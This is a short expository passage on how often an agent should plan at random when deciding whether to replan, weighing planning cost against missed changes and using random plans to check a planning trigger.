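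If planning takes two minutes, each undiscovered change wastes two minutes per trip, and a change happens once in 10,000 trips, the best rate is 1%. The designers may not know how common such changes are, but a rough guess is often good enough. If changes are really four times as common, the best rate is 2%, and staying at 1% raises the average time lost to planning and undiscovered changes by only a quarter. So choosing a rate doesn't take much more deliberation, at least when no single missed change is disastrous.

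Random planning also tests the trigger. If a random plan turns out better than the default while the trigger is silent, the trigger has missed a case where planning would have helped. If 300 random plans in a row, all made while the trigger was silent, only confirm the default, the agent can reasonably conclude that planning would have improved fewer than 1% of such decisions. An agent that plans at random on 1% of decisions needs about 30,000 decisions to collect that evidence, and conditions may change in the meantime. The estimate also depends on the quality of the planner. If the planner has no information about the floor, it will agree with the default in the corridor, and the agent will count driving on as the right decision.
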